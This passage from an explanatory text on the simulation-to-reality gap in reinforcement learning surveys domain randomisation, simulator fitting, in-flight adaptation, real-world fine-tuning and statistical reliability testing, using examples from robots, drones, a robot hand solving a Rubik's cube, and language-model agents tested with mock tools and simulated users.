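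The real throttle took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to respond, and the steering between 0.2 and 0.5, while the policy chose ten actions per second. These delays may have contributed to Policy A's failure, but simulating delays alone would not have predicted it, because Policy A still came first when Wiberg and colleagues added delays and noise to the simulated test. The simulator was probably missing something else about how the hydraulics respond to rapid switching.

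On flat ground, C₂ reached the target in all three of its runs, C₁ in two of three and B in one. C₁ moved most smoothly, and its reward stayed closest to the simulated level. With so few runs, the ranking of these policies is uncertain. The evidence on Policy A is even weaker, because a positioning error left it with only one usable run. On some runs the vehicle shook or its motors pulsated, which nobody had anticipated and the reward did not penalise.

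A much cheaper experiment shows how complete the failure can be. For *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a test system from parts costing less than 400 dollars, excluding the computers. An agent plays the video game Breakout, moving a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In the first condition, a simulation, the agent receives the exact screen image and the game waits for each action. In the second, a camera films the screen but the game still waits. In the third, the game runs on another computer without waiting, and the agent controls it through an electronic keyboard that holds each key down for 116 milliseconds, about seven frames of the game.

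The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play. Each figure is the mean score over the middle half of 100 games.

| Condition | Agent trained in simulation | Agent trained in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera, game waits | 0.006 | 0.65 |
| Camera and keyboard, game does not wait | 0.021 | 0.49 |

The simulation-trained agent fell from more than eleven times human level to almost random play. The camera alone was enough to cause this. Its picture was only somewhat darker, blurred and distorted, and a person could have played from it easily. Because the score was already near zero with the camera, we can't tell from this experiment how much harm the timing would have done by itself.

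Part of the drop came from the real task being harder to learn, since agents that trained with the camera for the same 10 million steps also stayed far below 11.6. They did learn the task, but training took 8 days with the camera alone and 19 days with the full system, compared with about 7 hours in simulation. The study used one game and one learning algorithm, and its simulated training included nothing to prepare the agent for a camera. The gap can be small when engineers do prepare their policies. For example, Bahnam and colleagues' racing drones flew real tracks in close to their simulated times.

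### Mock tools

Researchers also train and test language-model agents in simulated environments, where mock tools stand in for real software and a second language model often plays the customer. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers are rediscovering problems that roboticists have studied for years, and sort these problems by the part of the decision process in which they occur. The table gives an example for each part.

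| Part | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A blurred camera image | A typing error, or a request in another language |
| Action | A motor that responds late | Several tools with similar names |
| Transition | More friction than in the simulator | A tool that times out or returns half an answer |
| Reward | A landing judged from exact positions | A score that ignores fees and waiting time |

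An agent trained with tools that always work has no chance to learn what to do when one fails, just as a drone trained with perfect motors doesn't learn to cope with a weak one. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) changed four things in turn: the tools' descriptions, the user's request, the tools' output, and the conditions under which the tools ran. In more than 15,000 tests of seven models, agents that did well with clean tools became much less reliable, and altered output did the most harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite other tests in which changes to the reward, such as hidden fees, had the worst effect. *ToolRobustBench* had no category for costs, so the two findings don't conflict.

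An agent can understand a request in another language and still fail to carry it out. Suppose a customer writes in Chinese to change a delivery to Beijing. The agent picks the right tool but enters the city in Chinese characters, and the tool accepts only "Beijing". *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and found that this mismatch was a dominant cause of failure.

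| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

English scores did not predict scores in the other languages well. Qwen3-Next made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-5 in English but far more in Chinese. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although there is much less Igbo text to train on. One would expect the opposite if poor understanding were the main cause of the errors. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

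Luo and colleagues also tried several corrections that need no further training. These removed many of the errors, but none restored performance to the English level. Translating everything into English isn't a general solution either, since the right language depends on the tool. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studies the opposite convention, in which values that come from the user should stay in the user's language unless the tool's description requires another. For instance, a customer's message to a neighbour about a parcel should be delivered in the language the customer used.

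### Simulated users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated users with people. It uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Normally a language model plays the customer, the agent looks things up and makes changes in a database, and a program checks whether the final database is correct. The researchers compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

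Their index of similarity runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four describe behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty, and reactions when things go wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, and the sixth compares the ratings that the users give afterwards. Each behaviour score averages several measurements, and each measurement compares a model's figure M with the human figure H:

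100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of only 6.7. For politeness, the figures were 15.3% and 49%, which gives a score of 47.6.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek scored lowest on style, with 45.1 compared with 87.4 for people. The simulated customers were generally too polite and too wordy. They tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might begin with a vague request and let the agent ask for the details. When the agent made a mistake, they often suggested another approach instead of complaining.

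Such customers are easier to serve. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, and its completion rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The rates were lower with the four models trained specially to imitate people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role, not to greater realism.

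An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shop tasks. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which could easily reverse a comparison between two agents. The simulated users were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a company that relied on them would have the least reliable evidence of how well it serves those customers.

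The program that judges whether a conversation succeeded often disagrees with people. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. People aren't always right, since a customer can leave satisfied without noticing a wrong entry in the database. Later audits also found faults in some of the tasks. But an agent trained on the program's verdict would be optimising for something that its customers often don't consider success. Replacing the program with a language model would introduce a different error. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations more favourably than people did, by 18% of the scale overall, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

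More capable models are not reliably better at playing customers, and asking for realism may not help. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The study is limited by its use of one main agent and of participants who were mostly English speakers in the United States. They were also playing a role, so real customers with real losses may differ from them.

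*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) started from real conversations instead of role-play, using 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing. The researchers gave each user's goal to a simulator, which then held its own conversation. A language model described how each user behaved, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. Realistic simulated users would fall into these groups in the same proportions as real ones. On a measure where identical proportions give 0, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 in coding, while the closest of the 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246. The gap was larger in writing for every simulator.

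A simulator can fail this test by omitting things that real users do or adding things that they don't. Omissions are probably worse for training. If simulated customers never forget to give their order number, an agent loses no reward by never learning to ask for it, and further training with the same customers will not correct this.

The two studies also produced different results for HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people. It scored only 46.9 on the customer-service index but came very close to the best result in coding. A simulator that is realistic in one task may therefore be a poor choice for another. Mehri and colleagues found that a mix of two simulators with complementary habits matched real users more closely than either did alone.

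## Training policies to survive the transfer

Since the drone company can't make its simulator exact, it can train a policy to tolerate the remaining errors. The cheapest method requires no real flights. If that fails, the company can take measurements from the real drone, let the policy adjust itself during each flight, or continue training in the real world.

### Training on many simulators

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many versions of the simulator. With ξ again standing for the simulator's parameters, such as the parcel's weight or the delay before a command takes effect, and J for the expected return, the objective is

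max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ from a chosen distribution p.

The training loop is short:

1. Draw ξ from p.
2. Fly a simulated episode with these values.
3. Update the policy as in ordinary training.
4. Start again with a new ξ.

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace it to 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer from a simulator to a real robot. In 1997 Jakobi argued that controllers which work reliably under such noise will transfer no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. Recent methods mostly vary the simulator's physical parameters.

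The designer has to decide which parameters to vary. Five parameters with three values each give 243 combinations, but 20 such parameters give about 3.5 billion. In their review, Muratore and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the few that matter most, such as the terrain for a walking robot or gusts for a drone.

Most designers keep ξ fixed within an episode, though nobody has rigorously justified this. Changing it at every step can make the simulation physically unrealistic. For example, if the simulator resizes the cubes in a stack while they stay in place, they overlap or lose contact, and the stack moves although nothing has touched it. Random forces are an exception, and some methods apply a new one at every step.

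### Why memory helps

Suppose a drone approaches a landing pad with a parcel that is either heavy or light. It should brake now if the parcel is heavy and later if it is light, and the wrong choice loses δ points. A policy that responds only to position and speed brakes now with the same probability q in both cases. Its average loss is (1 − q)δ with a heavy parcel and qδ with a light one, so at least one of these losses is δ/2 or more. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves this bound for any policy that has no information about which environment it is in, however long it is trained.

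As in the epistemic POMDP, a policy with memory can avoid the compromise, because it can infer the parcel's weight from the drone's acceleration after take-off. If ξ stays fixed within each training episode, a recurrent network can learn to use the acceleration without anyone programming it to estimate the weight.

Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, give a small example. A simulated vehicle has to stop at a target and can't reverse if it overshoots. Its speed changes according to

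vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + θₐaₜ − θᵥvₜ₋₁,

where a is the throttle. The throttle's sensitivity θₐ and the drag θᵥ are hidden and change from one episode to the next. A policy with one step of history could not work out its speed. With two steps it could, but it often overshot because it did not know θₐ and θᵥ. With four or more, it reached the target in over 95% of episodes. The equation suggests why four is enough: two unknowns require two changes of speed, which require three speeds and so four positions.

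### The robot hand

In the best-known test of domain randomisation, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a policy in simulation to control a five-fingered hand with 20 driven joints. An ordinary program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube. The policy earned 5 points for each completed move and lost 20 for a drop, with smaller rewards for progress.

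Choosing the ranges by hand had taken the team months in an earlier project, so this time an algorithm chose them. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and both start at a single value based on measurements of the real hand. The algorithm, automatic domain randomisation, then adjusts the limits:

1. Pick one parameter and set it to one of its two limits. Draw the others at random from their current ranges.
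2. Run the policy and record how many goals it achieves.
3. After enough runs at that limit, average the results.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the limit outward. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inward.

The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them. The policy had a memory, and some random errors in its observations stayed constant for a whole episode while others changed at every step.

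Akkaya and colleagues used an easier task to measure the effect of the ranges. The hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 random orientations in a row. They tested each policy in 500 simulated trials and ten trials on the real hand.

| Training ranges | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
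| Automatic, after 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy with hand-chosen ranges also trained for 13.8 days, with the same network and settings as the automatic run. The two policies scored almost equally in simulation, so the simulated test, which used the hand-chosen ranges, did not predict the difference on the real hand. Ten trials give only a rough average, but the gap of 10.6 is nearly three times its standard error. The longest run also used more computation, so wider ranges may not be the only reason for its further gain.

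Manually chosen ranges may also suit only one version of a machine. A policy from the team's earlier project averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but 4.0 after the team changed the hardware.

Randomisation had an even larger effect on vision. A separate network estimated the cube's orientation from three cameras. When it was trained without random lighting, colours and camera positions, its average error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, about as bad as guessing. With randomisation, its average error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

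Training for the full task took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution needed 15 rotations, and in 20% when it needed 26, the hardest case. Most of the experiments used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, so they did not test vision alone.

### Ranges that are too wide

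Domain randomisation may prevent a policy from learning anything if the simulators vary too much. Akkaya and colleagues tested this by training policies from scratch on the block task with the ranges fixed at four widths. Wider ranges made training take longer, and all four policies learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew during training. The researchers suspect that on a hard enough task, a policy starting with wide ranges would never earn enough reward to learn from.

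Worst-case training also works poorly when the range of models is too narrow or too wide. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) trained policies against the worst model within a given radius of the nominal one, as in a robust MDP. On a simulated hopping robot, a small fixed radius left the policy fragile and a large one made it too cautious. Gradually widening the radius raised the average return under altered conditions by 24.1% across several tasks, compared with ordinary training and with other ways of setting the radius.

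Another objection is that a policy which has to work everywhere will be too cautious in any particular environment. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple control problem that allows a comparison of average-case and worst-case training. For example, a drone's deviation from its path might be multiplied by *a* at every step, after which the controller adds a correction and the air adds a random push. The penalty per step is the squared deviation plus 1,000 times the squared correction, so the best controller corrects no more than it has to. If the company estimates that *a* is 1.01, the best correction is 4.24% of the deviation. If *a* is really 1.05, the deviation still grows by about 0.8% per step with that correction, and the long-run penalty has no limit.

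Now suppose a is equally likely to be 0.97 or 1.05, which averages 1.01. The table shows the long-run cost per step of four controllers, each of which corrects a fixed percentage of the deviation. (With a known, the lowest possible costs would be 14 and 112.)

| Controller with | Correction | Cost if a = 0.97 | Cost if a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost at the average, a = 1.01 | 4.2% | 20 | No limit |
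| Smallest worst-case regret | 7.6% | 34 | 132 |
| Lowest average cost (randomisation) | 9.1% | 41 | 115 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 10.6% | 48 | 112 |

Domain randomisation is a little less cautious here than planning for the worst case, but it still keeps the drone stable in both cases, because an average that includes an unlimited penalty is itself unlimited. A fixed penalty of 50 points for a crash doesn't give this protection, which is why the policy with the best average return went through the alley.

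Fujinami and colleagues ask how quickly each method approaches the best possible cost as the company collects more data. Their robust controller minimises the worst regret over a confidence set, and their randomised one minimises the average cost over the same set. For both, the bound on the excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments. The bound for randomisation adds up the harm from the error in each unknown quantity, and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. The bound for robust control multiplies the largest of these harms by the number of unknowns, so it would be 18 times larger in a system with 18 unknowns where only one matters. This is only an upper bound, and nobody has proved that robust control is that much slower.

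Allowing for error in the estimate helps when data is scarce. In 500 simulated repetitions on a system with 18 unknowns, robust control and randomisation both stabilised the system after fewer experiments than a controller designed as if the estimate were exact. As data accumulated, randomisation improved faster than robust control and caught up with the controller designed without allowing for error. The early advantage over that controller has been proved only for robust control.

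These results assume that the real system lies within the range of the simulators with high probability. Randomisation can't correct an error that all the simulators share, such as the missing swirls of air in the alley, and Aljalbout and colleagues list turbulence among the effects that simplified models can't fully capture. Designers try to compensate with crude substitutes for the missing effects. Akkaya and colleagues, for example, disturbed the simulated hand with the output of random neural networks. A substitute works only if the missing effect resembles it, so Jakobi's claim that the simulator's inaccuracy doesn't matter is too strong unless "enough noise" means noise that resembles the missing effect.

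### Fitting the simulator to measurements

A few minutes of real data can show where the simulator is wrong. The basic method, system identification, sends the same commands to the real and the simulated drone and looks for the parameters that bring their movements closest together:

min over ξ of Σₜ ‖ xₜ(real) − xₜ(simulated with ξ) ‖².

The remaining uncertainty in ξ then gives a range for domain randomisation, so the two methods work well together.

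However, the measurements have to make it possible to estimate each parameter separately. If the drone always carries the same parcel, errors in the estimates of motor strength and parcel weight can cancel out, and the fit will look perfect. Flights with several known weights would expose these errors.

Sometimes no parameter values fit because the model has the wrong structure. Akkaya and colleagues compared their real and simulated robot hands and found that the last two joints of each simulated finger bent by about the same amount, while on the real hand one bent before the other. They added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers, then fitted the parameters to recorded movements. These changes improved performance significantly, even though the policy also trained with random variations.

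Motors are a common source of transfer problems, and engineers can replace the equations that simulate them with a neural network. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with a spring in each joint. They recorded about four minutes of movement and trained a network to predict a joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors. The simulator used ordinary physics for the body and the network for the motors. A policy trained in this simulator ran about 25% faster than the robot's previous record.

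Learned corrections go a step further and leave the simulator as it is, but add a prediction of its error:

next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction.

The racing drone Swift was trained this way. Its developers recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, fitted corrections for the drone's motion and its position estimates, and continued training in the corrected simulator. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list related methods, including one that learns a mapping between simulated and real experience and another that repeatedly revises the simulator's transition probabilities as real data arrives.

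Repetition is useful because a correction, like any learned model, is reliable only near the data used to fit it, and the new policy may fly faster or closer to walls than the one that collected the data. The company can then record the new policy's flights and fit the correction again. None of this helps with parameters that change after the measurements, such as the weight of the next parcel.

### Adapting during the flight

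A policy can deal with a new parcel if it identifies the parcel's effects while flying. Recurrent networks can learn to do this by themselves, but the learning is slow because the only signal is the reward. Since the simulator contains the true values, a faster method trains a teacher that receives them and then a student that has to infer them. The best-known example is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues built in 2021 for a small four-legged robot:

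1. In simulation, the teacher's policy receives the robot's state and 17 hidden values, including the load, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. One network compresses the 17 values into eight numbers, and the policy acts on those.
2. The student network learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of states and commands. The simulator supplies the right answers. During this stage the policy acts on the student's predictions, so the student also learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to.
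3. On the real robot, the student's predictions replace the teacher's information. They change ten times a second, while the policy sends 100 commands a second.

The robot needed no training in the real world. It walked over sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial, and it succeeded in 70% of trials down the steps of a hiking trail and 80% across piles of rubble. The student needs to recover only enough information about the 17 values to choose the right movement. If strong motors with a heavy load and weak motors with a light load require the same commands, confusing them does no harm.

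The student can infer only conditions that have already affected its movement, so while hovering in open air it cannot detect gusts in the alley ahead. A teacher that knows about the gusts will take a detour, but the student can at best predict an average of calm and gusty air, and the policy's response to that average may be wrong in both conditions.

Early in a flight, the student has few observations of its environment, so Han and Feng's method starts cautiously. It infers a summary of the environment from recent steps and evaluates each action by the CVaR of its cost. As experience accumulates, it raises α, which makes it less cautious. Han and Feng prove that without this extra caution, the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to the error in the summary, assuming that the real environment lies within the training range.

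The experiments compared five methods on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and in the other, a car follows another car. The table gives the results in 64 new environments, some of them outside the training range. Costs measure unsafe behaviour.

| Method | Robot: reward | Robot: cost (limit 10) | Car: reward | Car: cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
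| One simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Pessimistic safety estimates | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Adversary that falsifies observations | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| Adaptation with adjustable caution | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

In the robot task, domain randomisation kept its cost below 10 in training but was less safe in deployment than training on one simulator, so it was not too cautious here. Only the adaptive method stayed within both limits, but it lost nearly half the reward in the robot task. When Han and Feng removed the initial caution, the robot's cost started above the limit and fell as the estimate of its environment improved. Training against false observations gave poor protection in both tasks, perhaps because the new environments differed in other ways. All of these deployments took place in simulators, so the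 results provide little evidence about physical effects that a simulator leaves out.

### Learning on the real system

If the simulator lacks something essential, the policy has to learn it from the real world. The company can fine-tune the trained policy by copying it onto the real drone and continuing training there. But a policy learns only from the situations it encounters, and a policy that is optimal in the simulator may avoid the situations where the simulator is wrong.

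Suppose a drone passes 19 junctions and reaches a gate if it turns left at every one. The gate is closed in the simulator, so the best policy there turns right. In reality the gate is open and the route through it is shorter, but the drone has to get there to find out. If fine-tuning adds random turns to the simulated policy, the chance of 19 left turns in a row is at most one in 524,288 per flight. Using the simulator to train policies that together visit every junction would instead produce one that reaches the gate at once, because the simulator is accurate up to that point.

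Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this intuition in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*. The table compares three ways of collecting real data for tasks of H steps, where ε is the loss the company will accept and d measures how complicated the environment is.

| What the drone flies in reality | Real episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Its current best guess plus random actions, without a simulator | At least about 2^(H/2) in some tasks |
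| The simulator's optimal policy plus random actions | At least about 2^H in some tasks |
| Exploration policies from the simulator, followed by random actions | At most about d²H¹⁶/ε⁸ |

The second row applies when the company wants a loss well below the simulator's error. If it accepts a loss of 2H² times the largest error in any transition, the simulation lemma guarantees that the simulated policy is good enough without further learning. With exploration policies, more real data can bring the loss as close to zero as the company likes, provided the simulator is accurate enough for those policies to work.

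The random actions in the third row are essential because a policy that covers every kind of situation in the simulator may still miss one in reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that such a policy gets close enough for a short burst of random actions to cover what it misses, and they start this burst at each step of the task in turn.

The exponential bound 2^H exceeds the polynomial term H¹⁶ only when H is above 108, even before counting d and ε. The theorem also requires a very accurate simulator. For a 20-step version of the junction problem, the error in any transition can be at most about 0.0006 percentage points, so the proof covers a gate whose behaviour is very slightly wrong, but not one that is wrongly closed. The theorem shows how the difficulty grows with the length of the task, while the case for using the method in practice comes from experiments.

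In the main experiment, a real robot arm had to push a puck 75 millimetres wide from the centre of a table to its edge. Policies trained in simulation failed on the real arm, even when training included random friction and noisy observations. Wagenmaker and colleagues then compared two ways of continuing. One fine-tuned the policy from simulation on data it collected itself. The other collected data with 15 exploration policies, which had been rewarded in training both for doing the task and for behaving differently from one another. Fine-tuning alone failed in all six runs, settling on a poor way of pushing, while the runs with exploration policies all succeeded. A simulator too inaccurate for the task itself could still produce useful exploration policies, because touching the puck and learning how it slides doesn't take the precision needed to push it to the right place.

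The advantage was smaller when the simulated policy already came close to succeeding. In a simulated hammering task with an unfamiliar nail, the policy learned with fine-tuning alone, but more slowly and with a much lower final success rate.

Exploration is also the most dangerous of these remedies. A badly pushed puck does no damage, but a drone trying varied routes through a real alley will hit walls, so the company would have to hang nets there or use expendable drones.

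## Testing a policy and watching it in use

Before the company takes the nets down, it has to decide whether the trained policy crashes rarely enough. Once the drones are in service, the company needs protection against failures its tests missed.

### What a clean record establishes

If the true crash rate is p and the test flights are independent, the probability of n flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A policy that crashes on more than 1% of flights therefore has less than a one in twenty chance of completing 300 flights without a crash. In this sense, 300 crash-free flights give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the crash rate. After n crash-free flights, the bound is roughly 3/n.

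A single crash weakens the bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the general formula. After k failures in M trials, the upper bound is the largest e for which

Σ over j from 0 to k of C(M, j) eʲ (1 − e)ᴹ⁻ʲ ≥ β,

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to pick j trials out of M, and β is 5% for 95% confidence. With one crash, the company needs 473 flights for a bound of 1%.

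Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million flights without a failure. At ten minutes each, a hundred drones flying day and night would need about seven months. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying.

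The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the drone crashes on half of its flights near cranes and on no others. If 0.2% of test flights pass a crane, the overall crash rate is 0.1%, and 300 flights will probably all go well. If 20% of flights in use pass a crane, a hundred times the share in the test, the crash rate is 10%. If no situation is more than K times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most K times the bound. With K = 100, a bound of 1% becomes 100%, which is uninformative. An opponent can make K very large, as people did by using the ring strategy against KataGo.

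The flights also have to be independent. Three hundred flights on one calm afternoon count as only one trial of how the policy handles the weather. Choosing the policy with the best record also inflates that record, just as it inflates a simulated score. If the company tests 20 policies that each crash on 1% of flights, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete 300 flights without a crash.

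### Searching for rare failures

A company that can choose its test conditions doesn't have to wait for a rare failure to turn up. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test as long as the whole training run could still miss the problem. Their method uses records from training:

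1. For each training episode, record the starting position, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting position x. Early versions of the agent fail often, so there are enough failures to learn from.
3. To find a failure, draw many starting positions at random and run the final agent from the one with the highest f. Repeat until it fails.
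4. To estimate the failure rate, draw starting positions at random but keep each with probability √f(x). Give each failure a weight that cancels out the extra sampling.

Across five humanoid agents, the search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it found a collision after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The method depends on early versions of an agent failing in ways related to how the final version fails, so it could miss a weakness that appears only late in training.

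The weighting in step 4 is called importance sampling. Suppose one flight in a thousand goes through a windy alley, where the drone crashes 10% of the time, and it never crashes elsewhere. The true crash rate is one in 10,000. The company makes 500 test flights from the usual mix and 500 in windy alleys, and observes about 50 crashes. Windy flights are about 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

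The estimate is right on average if the test can include everything that happens in use, but one test can still be badly wrong. If the drone also crashed on one in 5,000 ordinary flights, the 500 ordinary flights would probably include no such crash, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of three. Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that allows for this. If the weighted failures in N tests have mean Z and variance V, and no weight can exceed W, then with confidence 1 − β the failure rate is at most

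Z + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

Drawing half the tests from the usual mix keeps W at 2. In the example, the last term alone is 1.7%, far above the estimate of 0.01%. By this formula, a bound of one in a million would take more than 17 million tests even if none failed, which is more than ordinary testing would need. A targeted search can find failures and estimate their rate with few tests, but it needs many to guarantee that the rate is tiny. It can still help when the rate is higher. In a simulated test of a car braking behind another, the weighted bound approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary one did.

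Weighting trials can also make a small test much less informative. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained robots on situations that a network predicted to be risky. When a real robot arm then had to pick up a banana and put it down, its estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%. However, the weights were so uneven that the 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Even if all 12 had succeeded, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 22%.

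Two other studies extend the search to systems without a conventional physics simulator. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looks for the kinds of input on which a language model is most likely to fail, then reweights the results. *StressDream* (2026) steers a learned video simulator toward pessimistic outcomes of a robot's actions. It also predicted failure for some recorded runs that had succeeded. Those predictions may be false alarms, or the robot may have been lucky.

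### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Simulated flights are cheap but biased, and real flights are unbiased but expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them in a method called SureSim:

1. Draw n + N situations at random from those the policy will face.
2. Recreate each one in the simulator and record the policy's score there, f.
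3. Pick n of them at random, run the policy in the real world too, and record the real score, Y.
4. Average the simulated scores over all n + N situations.
5. Add the average of Y − f over the n pairs, which corrects the simulator's bias.

Suppose the drone succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. The company repeats 50 of these with a real drone, which succeeds in 44. The simulated drone succeeded in 48 of the same 50, so the correction is −8 percentage points and the estimated real success rate is 87%.

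Whether this beats using the 50 real flights alone depends on which flights failed. If the two simulated failures were also real failures, the simulator was wrong about four flights, and the correction has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the real flights alone. If the two simulated failures were real successes, the simulator was wrong about eight flights, and the standard error rises to 5.5 points, so the company would do better to ignore the simulator.

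Badithela and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, using about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They repeatedly drew 60 objects that had both real and simulated scores, then added as many as 700 simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort, by the researchers' measure of hardware trials saved. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When they left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help.

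The correction is estimated from the 60 pairs, so more simulation can't remove its uncertainty. The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones, but here they came from a separate collection. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for fine manipulation, and the method could also correct scores from simulated users. It works better for averages than for rare disasters. If a drone crashes once in 1,000 flights, 50 real flights will probably include no crashes with which to estimate the simulator's error.

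### Verification over declared conditions

A third approach is to declare in advance which conditions the policy must handle, then test it on random samples of them. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this into training:

1. Declare a region of starting states, a distribution of disturbances, a time limit and the safety limits.
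2. Train the policy on a small set of scenarios until it breaks no limit in any of them.
3. Test it on new random scenarios. Count any broken limit, or any return below a promised minimum, as a counterexample.
4. Add the counterexamples to the training set, train again, and restart the test from zero.
5. When a full test finds no counterexample, enlarge the region and repeat. If no policy passes in the larger region, go back to the last one that did.

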